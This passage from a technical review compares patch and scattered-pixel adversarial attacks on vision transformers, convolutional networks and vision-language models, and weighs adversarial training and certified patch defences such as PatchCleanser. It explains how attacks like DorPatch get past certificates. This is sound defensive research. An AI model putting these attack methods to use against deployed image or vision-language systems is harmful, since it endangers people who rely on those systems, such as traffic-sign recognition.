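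Six models are too few to show that convolution is the cause. ALIGN differs from ResNet-50 in its training data, task and image size as well as its filters. Random squares were also the best baseline on AltCLIP, which is a transformer.

### Rewriting one tile

Gu, Tresp and Qin made a more controlled comparison in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021). They trained a ResNet-50 with the same recipe as DeiT-small, a vision transformer of similar size and accuracy, then attacked both models by changing one 16 by 16 pixel tile, or 0.5% of the image. Averaged over tile positions, the attack fooled DeiT-small 61.5% of the time and ResNet-50 30.6%. With two tiles, the rates rose to 95.4% and 59.3%.

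They attribute the vulnerability to attention, which shifts toward the attacked tile. Results from two other architectures support this explanation. Mixer takes the same kind of tiles as input but has no attention, and the attack fooled it only 31.4% of the time. Swin transformers limit attention to local regions and were about as robust as convolutional networks. Dividing the scores Zᵢⱼ by a constant greater than 1, which evens out the attention weights, also made DeiT more robust with little loss of accuracy.

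The attacked tile probably doesn't dominate attention as completely as they assume, though. They treat its attention weight as close to 1, but in their own measurements on DeiT-small, the tile accounted for only about 2% of the total gradient, roughly four times its share of the image. Gradients aren't attention weights, but a tile that received nearly all the attention would presumably account for more of the gradient.

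A better attack almost removes the difference between transformers and convolutional networks. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, briefly optimised a 16 by 16 patch at each of 365 positions, then used most of the computation on the best fifth of those positions. The attack reduced accuracy to 0.0% for DeiT-S (the same design as DeiT-small), 1.2% for ResNet-50, and 4.1% for XCiT-S, a transformer that also contains convolutions.

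Placing the patch well helps more against ResNet-50, which explains some of this change. Gu and colleagues found that a patch worked about equally well anywhere on DeiT, but better near the centre on a ResNet, even when the main object was in a corner. Their average over positions therefore understates what an attacker who chooses the position can do to a ResNet.

Whether a patch has to line up with the tiles depends on when the attacker chooses its position. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) treats exact alignment as a serious obstacle for transformer patches, because a one-pixel shift can ruin them. In tests by Gu and colleagues, a finished patch fooled DeiT-S about 0.3% of the time after a one-pixel shift and about 8% of the time after a shift of a whole tile. But patches made for ResNet-50 also failed almost completely after either shift. Alignment matters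 much less if the attacker optimises the patch for an unaligned position from the start. Croce and Hein reduced DeiT-S's accuracy to 0.0% with both aligned and unaligned patches, and on XCiT-S the unaligned ones were slightly stronger.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports the opposite ranking, with patches succeeding on 7.04% of images for ResNet-50 and 0.71% for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Rates this low suggest that the patches were weak or weren't made for these networks. Gu and colleagues found that DeiT handles tiles damaged by ordinary noise or blur better than ResNet does, so transformers may well be good at ignoring patches not designed to attract their attention.

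### The same pixels in more tiles

None of these patch results shows whether a transformer narrows the gap in effectiveness between a patch and scattered pixels. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) come closer to testing this in *Patch-Fool*, where they fixed the share of the picture that an attack could change and varied the number of tiles over which it could spread the changes. The table gives the remaining accuracy in per cent.

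| Tiles available | DeiT-S, 0.05% changed | ResNet-50, 0.05% changed | DeiT-S, 0.5% changed | ResNet-50, 0.5% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0 | 57.0 | 7.9 | 24.0 |
| 4 | 66.0 | 48.0 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 67.8 | 39.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 65.8 | 40.3 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| All 196 | 68.4 | 49.2 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

Spreading the changes helped far more against the convolutional network. When the attack changed 0.05% of the picture, about 25 pixels, spreading them barely mattered on DeiT-S but lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by up to 18 points. Under the token explanation, scattered changes should instead be especially harmful to a network like DeiT-S, which processes the image as separate tiles.

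At a budget of 0.5%, an attacker limited to one tile changes almost all of it, so the top row is in effect a patch attack. DeiT-S's accuracy is already so low there that spreading the changes over more tiles can reduce it by only a few points. A budget of 0.3% leaves more room for accuracy to fall. At that budget, going from one tile to all of them lowered accuracy from 26.8% to 14.0% on DeiT-S and from 30.7% to 0.8% on ResNet-50.

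These searches also missed some attacks that would have worked. An attacker who can use all 196 tiles can do anything that an attacker limited to 16 can, yet on ResNet-50 with 0.05% changed, accuracy was 49.2% with all 196 tiles and 39.8% with 16. The mask also appears to count colour channels separately, so the spread-out attacks may change a larger share of pixels than the stated percentages. Neither problem explains why spreading helped so much more on ResNet-50 than on DeiT-S, unless the search was much worse on DeiT-S.

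Croce and Hein's other tests support the same conclusion. They attacked networks that had been trained to resist faint changes. Each attack altered 100 free pixels, a 16 by 16 patch (256 pixels) or a frame two pixels wide. These are the accuracies that remained, in per cent.

| Network | Free pixels | Patch | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.6 | 16.3 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50, modified | 14.5 | 17.1 | 20.8 |
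| ConvNeXt-T | 16.4 | 21.9 | 18.7 |
| XCiT-S | 20.8 | 18.7 | 21.6 |
| DeiT-S | 24.5 | 21.4 | 25.8 |

On ResNet-50, the free pixels did much more damage than the patch, even though the patch covered more than twice as many pixels. On the two transformers, the patch did slightly more damage. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, fell in between.

The modified ResNet-50 is the most useful row. It is still a convolutional network, but its first layer reads separate tiles instead of overlapping windows, and later layers filter each channel separately. Its accuracy against free pixels more than doubled, while its accuracy against patches hardly changed. A likely reason for the gain is that a single pixel has less influence in the new first layer. In a standard ResNet-50, a pixel is one of 49 in each window and falls in about 12 windows. In a network with 16 by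 16 tiles, it is one of 256 and falls in a single tile. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tiles from that of the other changes.

The patch's small lead on transformers may come from a weak search for free pixels. Croce and Hein chose those pixels mainly by random search, which *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found to work poorly on an XCiT trained to resist faint changes. With 50 pixels, the XCiT kept 40.3% accuracy under random search and 30.5% under a gradient attack. That difference is much larger than the patch's lead of two or three points, so a better search might put free pixels ahead on transformers too.

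### Vision-language models

Many models that answer questions about pictures still use transformer encoders. One is Qwen3-VL, which merges neighbouring tiles into tokens that each correspond to a region of the picture. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) attacks this model with faint changes across the whole picture, so it doesn't test patches or scattered pixels.

*XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) restricts changes to a thin X of 1,532 pixels, about 1% of the picture. This reduced the accuracy of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an open version of CLIP, from 97% to 30% on 300 pictures. Of seven shapes with the same number of pixels, the X fooled the model most often. *XSPA* fixes the X's position and outline before the attack begins, and caps how far each colour can change. An attack that could choose any 1,532 pixels might do better still.

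*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only the model's written answers. It blanks out one block of the picture at a time to see which block changes the answer most, then fills that block with noise and adjusts the noise over repeated queries. If the answer is still close to the original, it moves on to the next block. The attack never tries scattered pixels, and because it scores each block separately, it could miss blocks that matter only in combination.

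*CaptionFool* tried both patches and scattered pixels, but its scattered-pixel search was too weak to show which shape works better. A fair test on these models would start that search from the best patch found, then move pixels one at a time.

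## Does training against one shape protect against the other?

Training a network on scattered-pixel attacks gives it some protection against patches, but less than training on patches does. Tests with patches also show that such a network is weaker against scattered pixels than its published results suggest. It is still unclear whether patch training protects against scattered pixels, because the main studies of patch training didn't test this.

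### Training on scattered pixels

Adversarial training puts one optimisation inside another:

min over w of the average, over all training images, of max over δ of L(w, x + δ)

The inner part searches for the allowed change δ that raises the loss L most, and the outer part adjusts the network's weights w to lower the loss on the attacked image. Finding the true maximum is impractical for a deep network, so the trainer runs a short attack on each batch of images. Zhong and Liu use 20 steps of Sparse-PGD in training, compared with up to 10,000 when they test the finished network. Training with 20 steps of random search produced networks with hardly any robustness.

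The settings of this short attack matter a lot. A CIFAR-10 network tested against 20 changed pixels did best when the attack could change 120 pixels in training. It kept 61.7% accuracy, compared with 34.0% when training used 20 pixels and 55.5% when it used 200. Picking one of the two versions of Sparse-PGD at random for each batch also helped, as either version alone gave at most 41.5%. The 61.7% network was trained with TRADES, which trains on the original images and penalises the network if its prediction changes under attack. Plain adversarial training gave 36.2%.

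On ImageNet-100, which uses 100 of ImageNet's labels, the researchers used the plain method to train a network against attacks of up to 1,200 pixels, then tested it against attacks of up to 200. They also trained separate networks on patches and on rows. For 3 by 3 patches, they again allowed more patches in training than in testing, and the network was 72.3% accurate against two patches. When they instead made the training patches larger, accuracy was 67.9%.

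The table shows the accuracy that remained, in per cent, under the combined attack Sparse-AutoAttack.

| Data and attack | Most pixels changed | No defence | Trained on free pixels | Trained on the tested shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, free pixels | 20 | 0.0 | 61.7 | – |
| CIFAR-10, two 3 by 3 patches | 18 | 1.7 | 46.7 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10, one 5 by 5 patch | 25 | 1.7 | 26.7 | 55.9 |
| CIFAR-10, one row | 32 | 1.0 | 53.9 | 77.3 |
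| ImageNet-100, free pixels | 200 | 0.0 | 61.2 | – |
| ImageNet-100, two 10 by 10 patches | 200 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 35.8 |
| ImageNet-100, one 14 by 14 patch | 196 | unclear | 14.6 | 39.6 |
| ImageNet-100, one row | 224 | 5.2 | 65.8 | 76.6 |

(The paper gives 1.7% for the unclear entry, but that is impossible with 500 test images, each worth 0.2 points. Most of the results in that row also repeat the CIFAR-10 results for a 5 by 5 patch, so this looks like a copying error.)

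On CIFAR-10, training on free pixels helps considerably against patches, although training on patches helps much more. On ImageNet-100, training on free pixels raises accuracy against two patches by only six points. Zhong and Liu conclude that adversarially trained networks are inherently limited because their robustness doesn't carry over to kinds of perturbation absent from their training.

### What the patches show about scattered pixels

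The result for two 3 by 3 patches means that the CIFAR-10 network's true accuracy against 20 free pixels is at most 46.7%, not 61.7%. The correction is much larger on ImageNet-100, where two 10 by 10 patches change at most 200 pixels. The network's true accuracy against 200 free pixels is therefore at most 10.0%, not 61.2%. Of the 500 test images, 306 survived the search for free pixels but only 50 survived the patches, so the search missed a working attack on at least 256 images.

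Zhong and Liu don't draw this conclusion. It comes from comparing two of their tables, and it depends on both tables describing the same networks and test images. The networks appear to be the same, since their clean accuracies match exactly (89.8% on CIFAR-10 and 86.2% on ImageNet-100). Both ImageNet-100 tests used 500 images. The free-pixel test on CIFAR-10 used the whole test set of 10,000 images, but the paper doesn't give the number for the patch test. The code for an earlier version, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024), *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models*, has example commands for free-pixel tests but none for patch tests. Even if the patch test used only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a gap of 15 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

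The true accuracies could be even lower, because free pixels may cause errors on some images that the patches don't. If both CIFAR-10 tests used the same images, and an image counts as robust only when it survives both attacks, robust accuracy would be between 18.6% and 46.7%, depending on how much the failures overlap. The 5 by 5 patch changes 25 pixels, so it shows that accuracy against 25 free pixels is at most 26.7%, but it gives no limit for a budget of 20.

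The 14 by 14 patch gives a second check on ImageNet-100, because its 196 pixels also fit within the budget of 200. LOAP, the patch attack that moves the patch in small steps, reduced the free-pixel network's accuracy to 10.2%. That is lower than the 14.6% in the table because Sparse-AutoAttack doesn't include LOAP. Some other results for this patch size are impossible with 500 images, so the two 10 by 10 patches are better evidence.

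Newer results may have the same problem. In 2025, Zhong and colleagues improved free-pixel training by adding random noise to the training images and replacing hard labels with soft ones, which give some probability to other labels. On CIFAR-10, training with 20-step attacks raised accuracy against 20 free pixels to 65.5%. Training with one-step attacks raised it to 63.0% and took 50 minutes instead of over five hours. They tested these networks with several free-pixel attacks but left patches and other structured attacks to future work. Running the two-patch attack on the new networks would show whether the improvement is real.

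### An unseen shape or a missed attack?

The patches in the original result were already within the threat model used in training, because an attack that may change any 120 pixels may change two small blocks. Presumably the 20-step search seldom produced such blocks, so the network got little training against them. If so, the network became robust only to the kinds of free-pixel attacks that this search tends to find.

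This also happens when the shape stays the same. The table compares a network's percentage accuracy under the attack used to train it with its lowest percentage accuracy in the published tests.

| Attack used in training | Test | Under the training attack | Lowest published |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 20 free pixels, CIFAR-10 | 61.1 | 4.5 |
| Sparse-PGD, one step | 20 free pixels, CIFAR-10 | 90.4 | 0.0 |
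| Sparse-PGD, 20 steps | 20 free pixels, CIFAR-10 | 81.7 | 46.7 (using patches) |
| LOAP | two 10 by 10 patches, ImageNet-100 | 72.4 | 0.0 |
| Sparse-PGD, 20 steps | two 10 by 10 patches, ImageNet-100 | 35.8 | 35.8 |

The oddest result is from Zhong and colleagues, whose one-step network correctly labelled 90.4% of attacked images but only 77.5% of clean ones. Sparse-AutoAttack still fooled it every time.

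The LOAP result is the clearest evidence that shape alone doesn't explain why these defenses fail. The network was trained and tested on patches of the same size, yet its accuracy fell to zero against an attack with a better search. On CIFAR-10, training with LOAP left 47.1% accuracy against two 3 by 3 patches, almost exactly the same as training on free pixels. The two equal figures in the last row are more reassuring, but perhaps only because nobody has yet published a stronger patch attack on that network.

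Shape also seems to affect how well training on free pixels protects a network. A row, which is one pixel thick, does about as much damage as a patch on undefended networks, but far less on networks trained on free pixels. One row of 32 pixels left the CIFAR-10 network with 53.9% accuracy, while a 5 by 5 patch, with fewer pixels, left it with 26.7%. The difference is even larger on ImageNet-100, where a row left 65.8% and two patches left 10.0%.

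One possible explanation is that training on free pixels makes a network give less weight to any pixel that differs sharply from most of its neighbours, much like the median filter that removed thin scratches but would leave most of a solid patch. Zhong and Liu didn't test this explanation. A row may also cover less of the object than a well-placed patch.

### Training on patches

Rao and colleagues trained networks against 8 by 8 patches, using CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. They added patches to half of each training batch and left the rest clean. They then tested every network against patches optimised for both colour and position. These are the robust errors, in per cent.

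| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Random colours, random positions | 99.9 | 79.9 |
| Optimised colours, one fixed position | 85.1 | 93.9 |
| Optimised colours, random positions | 63.3 | 16.4 |
| Optimised colours and positions | 45.1 | 10.6 |

Training against a patch at one fixed position gave very narrow protection. On traffic signs, a network trained this way had an error of 3.0% when the test patch stayed at that position, but 93.9% when the patch could move. It did worse than a network trained only on patches of random colours in random positions.

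Patch training didn't reduce accuracy on clean images, although adversarial training on faint changes often does. On CIFAR-10, the clean error fell from 9.7% to 8.8%. Rao and colleagues suggest that images with patches differ so much from ordinary ones that learning to handle them doesn't interfere with classifying ordinary images. Training on patches made for single images also helped against a universal patch aimed at one label, reducing the error from 74.8% to 9.1%.

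Optimising the position isn't always the best use of computation. Each step of LOAP's full position search needs five runs of the network instead of one. When every training attack had 50 runs, random positions gave an error of 35.7% on CIFAR-10 and full position search gave 56.5%, probably because the random patches had 50 colour steps and the moving patches had only ten. On traffic signs, a search that tried one direction at a time, which needs less computation than the full search, did best, with an error of 10.4% compared with 20.0% for random positions.

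These errors are probably too low, because a stronger attack could raise them. An attack with only 50 steps and three restarts produced an error of 24.4% on the best CIFAR-10 network, while the full set of attacks raised it to 45.1%. All of those attacks were versions of LOAP, and Zhong and Liu later found that Sparse-PGD could defeat LOAP-trained networks that often withstood LOAP. They used different networks and patch sizes, so their results don't show how much Sparse-PGD would raise Rao and colleagues' errors.

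Rao and colleagues also tested a defence designed for scattered changes, and a patch exposed a weakness in it, as with Sparse-PGD training. The defence uses a sparse Fourier transform, which rebuilds the image from a limited number of wave patterns to separate it from a limited number of corrupted values. They set the limit on corrupted values to 192, the number of channel values in an 8 by 8 colour patch. A defence that could remove any 192 corrupted values would remove the patch too, but the error on CIFAR-10 was still 96.7%. A version that processed the image in blocks had an error of about 91%.

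In *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023) learn a distribution of harmful patch positions, with several peaks, and draw training examples from it instead of searching for the single most harmful position. They report that the distributions are similar across different models, which helps an attacker but suggests that a defender can prepare for attacks made on another network. Sampling many positions addresses the narrow coverage that made training at a fixed position fail, but the method still covers only patches.

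### From rectangles to glasses and stickers

Robustness can carry over between shapes that are both fairly compact. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) wanted a defence against printed glasses, stickers on stop signs and universal patches without training for each one. All of these attacks cover part of the object with something the attacker designed, so the researchers trained on a simpler attack that places a rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fills it with any colours. They describe it as similar to an L0 attack, except that the changed pixels must be contiguous, which reflects common physical limits.

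The usual defences had done poorly. Against strong glasses attacks, the best network trained on faint changes kept less than 40% accuracy, and its accuracy on clean faces was below 70%, about 20 points lower than the original network's. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the most common prediction, often fell to nearly zero. On 40 images of stop signs, smoothing kept slightly over 60%, while the best network trained on faint changes kept less than 50%. The networks trained on faint changes resisted those changes much better, so Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results to the mismatch between the two kinds of attack rather than to a general failure of training.

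They report that networks trained on rectangles were highly robust to all three physical attacks, even though glasses aren't rectangular and the stop-sign attack uses several stickers. This counts against a strict reading of Zhong and Liu's conclusion, because the networks had not seen those shapes in training. But the tests were limited, because the attacks were simulated on digital images, and Rao and colleagues point out that the third test used universal patches, which are weaker than patches designed for each image.

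### Patch training against free pixels

Zhong and Liu tested each patch-trained network only on the shape it had trained on. Rao and colleagues tested theirs only on patches, and Wu and colleagues chose attacks that someone could carry out on a physical object. None of them reports how well a patch-trained network resists scattered few-pixel attacks.

The CIFAR-10 network trained on 3 by 3 patches kept 72.3% accuracy against two of them. An attacker who can change any 20 pixels can also place two such patches, which cover at most 18 pixels, so the network's accuracy against 20 free pixels is at most 72.3%. It could be close to zero, since learning to resist compact blocks might do nothing against isolated dots. It could also be higher than that of the network trained on free pixels, which is at most 46.7%. A tester could find out by running the same pool of free-pixel and patch attacks on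 both networks.

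## How much more can be guaranteed against a patch?

Defenders can guarantee far more against one patch than against the same number of pixels scattered anywhere in the image. On CIFAR-10, published certificates based on the same kind of vote cover about 58% of images against any 5 by 5 patch, but only about 13% against any 25 pixels. Unlike the results of adversarial training, a certificate holds against every attack within its stated limit. For patches, that limit includes their number and often their size.

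### Voting on partial views

Both of these certificates use a network to label many views of the picture, each showing only a small part of it. The label with the most votes wins. A view that shows none of the changed pixels is the same before and after the attack, so its vote can't change. If a share Δ of the views show at least one changed pixel, the attacker can take at most Δ of the votes from the right label and add at most Δ to a rival.

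Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, applied this to free pixels. Each view shows j pixels chosen at random from the d pixels in the picture. There are C(d, j) ways to choose them, and C(d − k, j) of those avoid all k changed pixels. The touched share is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(d − k, j) / C(d, j)

wherever the attacker puts the k pixels. There are far too many views to label them all, so the defence samples 10,000 and calculates a lower bound on the right label's share of the vote. The certificate requires that bound to exceed 0.5 + Δ, and it holds with 95% confidence.

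For patches, Levine and Feizi showed the network a band of s neighbouring columns instead. A band that runs off the right edge continues at the left. An m by m patch overlaps a band that starts at any of m + s − 1 columns, so on a picture w columns wide the touched share is

Δ = (m + s − 1) / w

A CIFAR-10 picture has only 32 such bands. The defence can label them all and count the votes exactly, so the certificate holds with certainty. The right label must lead every rival by at least 2(m + s − 1) votes, plus one more if the rival would win a tie. The researchers also tried square blocks of s by s pixels. The touched share is then (m + s − 1)² divided by the total number of pixels, and the required lead is 2(m + s − 1)² votes, with the same tie rule.

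### Twenty-five pixels on a small picture

Suppose an attacker may change 25 pixels of a 32 by 32 picture, and the defender wants those changes to affect at most a quarter of the views.

| What one view shows | Pixels shown | What the attacker changes | Touched share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 11 | any 25 pixels | 23.9% |
| Random pixels | 12 | any 25 pixels | 25.8% |
| Random pixels | 128 | any 25 pixels | 96.6% |
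| Band 4 columns wide | 128 | 5 by 5 patch | 25% |
| Block of 12 by 12 | 144 | 5 by 5 patch | 25% |

When an attack can touch 25% of the votes, the right label needs about three quarters of them if all the others go to one rival. A network given 128 pixels of a dog can reach that share much more often than one given 11.

Bands have an advantage against patches because a patch can touch so few of them, not because they are easier to recognise than scattered pixels. On clean CIFAR-10 images, voting over views of 125 random pixels was 83.8% accurate, and voting over 4-column bands was 84.0% accurate. On ImageNet, voting over views of 1,000 random pixels was 61.0% accurate, while voting over 25-column bands was only 44.6% accurate, even though each band shows 5,600 pixels.

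These are the CIFAR-10 results, in per cent.

| Views | What the attacker may change | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random pixels | any 25 pixels | 68.3 | 13.3 |
| 50 random pixels | any 25 pixels | 74.7 | 0 |
| Bands 4 columns wide | 5 by 5 patch | 84.0 | 58.1 |
| Blocks of 12 by 12 | 5 by 5 patch | 86.4 | 56.1 |

The bands certified 57.6% of a separate set of test images. The band and block settings in the table gave the highest certified accuracy for their type, and both have a touched share of exactly 25%. Larger views make each vote more reliable but let the attacker change more votes.

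With 25 random pixels per view, the attacker touches 46.5% of the views, so the right label needs more than 96.5% of the votes to be guaranteed. Few images qualify because the network labelled only 57.7% of such views correctly on average. With 28 or more pixels per view, the attacker touches more than half of the views, and even a unanimous vote can't guarantee the label.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to free pixels, because the researchers tried no CIFAR-10 views with fewer than 25 pixels. On MNIST, views of five pixels certified 7.6% of images against 25 changed pixels, while views of 25 pixels certified none. The bands also benefit from exact counting. When the researchers sampled bands at random, as they had to do for free pixels, the best certified accuracy was 50.4%, so most of the gap remained.

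A missing certificate doesn't mean an attack exists. On MNIST, the free-pixel method certified half of the images against changes to eight pixels, but the attack the researchers ran had to change a median of 31. The method certified half of the images against changes to seven pixels on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet.

### Small windows and two rounds of masks

*PatchGuard* (2020) gets its partial views inside a single network, whose final features each depend on a small window of the picture, called a receptive field. A small patch can therefore corrupt only a few features. Because a few extreme values can still outweigh all the others in an average, PatchGuard also detects and masks suspicious features before it combines the rest.

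The small windows make the network worse at recognising ordinary pictures. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that the best certified defences of this kind labelled about 55% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 80% to 90% for the best undefended networks. This limits their certified accuracy, which can't be higher than their accuracy on clean images.

PatchCleanser avoids this problem by hiding a small part of the picture and showing an ordinary network the rest. The defender chooses a set of masks, usually 36, so that at least one of them completely covers the patch wherever it is. The defence then works in two rounds:

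1. Label the picture under each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that gave a minority label, leave it in place, and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all of these doubly masked pictures get the same minority label, return it.
3. If no minority label passes, return the majority label from the first round.

The certificate requires the network to label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose it does, and an attacker adds a patch that makes the network label most masked views "cat" instead of "dog". The network still outputs "dog" when the mask covers the patch, so the first round can't agree on "cat". With that mask in place, the network also outputs "dog" under every second mask, so the defence returns "dog". A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks will cover the patch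 and change the label back to "dog".

Checking every mask and every pair of masks takes 666 runs of the network per image. *PatchCURE* (2023) combines the two approaches by applying double masking to the features of a network with small receptive fields.

The next table gives certified accuracy in per cent against one square patch. A 2.4% patch on CIFAR-10 is about 5 by 5 pixels.

| Defence | ImageNet, 2% patch | CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch |
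|---|---|---|
| Band smoothing | 14.0 | 56.2 |
| PatchGuard, best version | 26.0 | 57.7 |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 62.1 | 89.1 |
| CertMask, vision transformer | 75.5 | 96.4 |

The last row comes from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which uses a single round of masks arranged so that exactly six of them cover any patch. If the masked images get different labels, the defence returns the label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if no label does.

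This rule, as they describe it, has a gap. Suppose the six masks that cover the patch give "dog". If an attacker turns all the other views to "cat", the rule still returns "dog", because that label appears exactly six times. But if the attacker leaves one of those other views as "dog", the count is seven and the rule returns the majority label, "cat". The 75.5% is therefore probably closer to the share of images on which the defence could detect a patch than to the share on which it must return the right label. Xiang and colleagues got a similar figure, 74.3%, from an older one-round method that only raises an alarm. PatchCleanser's 62.1% is a safer figure for recovering the right label.

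Detecting a patch is easier to guarantee than labeling the image correctly despite it. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports a detector that can certify almost every image it labels correctly, against patches covering 2% of an ImageNet picture. However, an alarm doesn't supply the right label, and triggering it every time may be enough for an attacker.

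Masking defences also depend on how well the network classifies partly hidden images. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser certified 1.7% of traffic-sign images with one network and 4.8% with another, against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Training the networks on masked signs raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%. Without that training, PatchCleanser still labelled over 70% of signs correctly under actual patches, but those patches targeted the undefended networks, so a patch designed to beat the defence might do more damage.

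### What the defender has to declare

A defender using bands doesn't have to choose a patch size beforehand. The lead in the vote shows how large a patch the label can withstand, and Levine and Feizi found that the best band width hardly depended on patch size. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) calls PatchGuard's guarantee "brittle" by comparison, because a model set up for one patch size has no certified robustness to even slightly larger patches.

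PatchCleanser needs a maximum patch size to build its masks. On a 224 by 224 picture, six mask positions along each side are about 33 pixels apart. Each mask must then be 64 pixels wide so that at least one position fully covers any 32 by 32 patch. Certified accuracy falls gradually as the declared size grows beyond the true size. With the declared area set to four times the true area, PatchCleanser still did better than all the earlier defences. If the true patch is larger than declared, the proof no longer applies.

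The guarantee also weakens as patches grow. PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of ImageNet images against a 64 by 64 pixel patch and 20.5% against a 112 by 112 pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the image.

Xiang and colleagues tested other shapes and numbers of patches on 500 images from each dataset. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

| What the attacker may use | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
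|---|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the picture | 68.2 | 92.6 |
| Any one rectangle, up to 1% | 49.8 | 82.6 |
| One square, 2% | 63.2 | 91.2 |
| Two squares, 1% each | 45.8 | 76.6 |

Splitting a single patch into two squares with the same total area lowers certified accuracy on ImageNet by 17 points. The defence needs two masks in each round, so the network has to classify the image correctly with up to four parts hidden. The number of mask combinations also grows quickly with the number of patches. With 36 mask positions, certifying one image takes about 198,000 runs of the network for two patches and 25.5 million for three.

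An attacker who changes 25 separate pixels is the extreme case, because each pixel acts as a tiny patch. Certifying against all 25 would require up to 50 masks at once, which is enough to hide the whole picture if the defender uses 36 mask positions. One-pixel masks would leave nearly everything visible, but there are far too many ways to place 25 of them to check.

Bands fail with even fewer pixels. On a CIFAR-10 image, eight pixels spaced four columns apart touch all 32 of the 4-column bands, so a vote that can withstand a 25-pixel patch guarantees nothing against eight pixels that can be placed anywhere.

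### DorPatch and the broken assumption

*DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) exploited this dependence on a single patch. Despite its name, it is a group-sparse attack that changes tiles of 7 by 7 pixels spread across the picture. A budget of 3% of a 224 by 224 image allows about 30 tiles.

The attack optimises the tiles to work even when some are hidden. At each step, it makes 128 copies of the picture, blanks out random squares in each, and adjusts the tiles to fool the network on all of them. Blanking one square per copy is meant to make PatchCleanser return a wrong label, and blanking two prepares the picture for its certificate check, which uses pairs of masks. Because PatchCleanser checks whether views agree, an untargeted attack first finds the wrong label that most copies share, then optimises the tiles to produce it.

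The researchers tested 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the undefended network had labelled correctly. "Certified wrong" is the share of attacked pictures that received a wrong label and passed PatchCleanser's check.

| Attack | Share of picture changed | Largest patch PatchCleanser was set to cover | Accuracy with PatchCleanser | Certified wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOAP, one square | 3% | 3% | 89.5% | 0.0% |
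| RP2, several stickers | 3% | 3% | 56.4% | 0.8% |
| DorPatch | 3% | 3% | 10.2% | 49.8% |
| DorPatch | 12% | 12% | 1.0% | 75.8% |

PatchCleanser's theorem requires that the network label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, and that at least one mask cover everything the attacker changed. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply to DorPatch's 30 scattered tiles, because no mask covers all of them.

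The wrong certificates also arose because He and colleagues ran the check on pictures that had already been attacked. On such pictures, it can only test whether the masked views agree. If they do, adding one more patch of the declared size can't change the label, but the label may already be wrong. Xiang and colleagues designed the check for clean test images with known labels, to estimate how often the defence will succeed, and they explicitly don't promise anything about individual images in use. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends certified patch defences to pictures with several labels, likewise uses its certification procedure only for evaluation.

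If the attacker had only one patch, passing this check would still be useful evidence. An attacked picture that passed would differ from the clean one by a single patch, so the defence would have to give both the same label. That label could be wrong only if the defence got the clean picture wrong, which is consistent with LOAP's 0.0%. The argument fails for DorPatch because the attacked and clean pictures differ in about 30 places.

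*MRCert* (2026) measures certification on attacked pictures that fool the undefended network. It counts a picture only if the defence restores the true label and certifies it, so wrong certificates don't raise the score.

Spreading the changes out removes the guarantee, but it doesn't by itself produce a successful attack. RP2 also uses separate pieces, and PatchCleanser still correctly labelled more than half of the pictures RP2 had altered at the 3% budget. The attack must also keep working when the defence hides a few of its tiles, and DorPatch prepares for this by using random blank squares during optimisation. When He and colleagues removed those squares, accuracy under the defence rose from 10.2% to 86.7%, and no wrong label passed the check.

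The researchers also gave PatchCleanser two masks at a time, which raised accuracy only from 10.2% to 16.3%. They ran just the first round because of the computation required, but two masks can't cover 30 tiles anyway.

They argue that an attack like DorPatch can evade any certified defence that assumes the changes are confined to a small region. Band smoothing makes that assumption, so tiles spread across the width of the picture can defeat its guarantee by touching every band. Randomised ablation certifies against changed pixels wherever they are, but its median ImageNet certificate covers 16 pixels, while DorPatch's 3% budget is about 1,500.

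## Which attacks survive resizing, printing, cameras and a change of model?

Most of the attacks so far edit the exact grid of numbers that the classifier receives. An attacker who uploads a photograph or puts a sticker on a sign has less control, because photographing, saving and resizing an image can change those numbers before they reach the classifier. These steps blur small details, so they damage isolated pixels far more than a large block of one colour.

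### One pixel through a camera

Suppose a road sign 60 cm wide spans 60 pixels of the classifier's input. Each pixel then covers 1 cm of the sign, so the physical version of a one-pixel attack is a 1 cm square sticker. The sticker recolours one pixel completely if it lines up exactly with the pixel grid. But if the view shifts by half a pixel sideways and half a pixel down, the sticker covers a quarter of each of four pixels, and each pixel shows only a quarter of the intended change.

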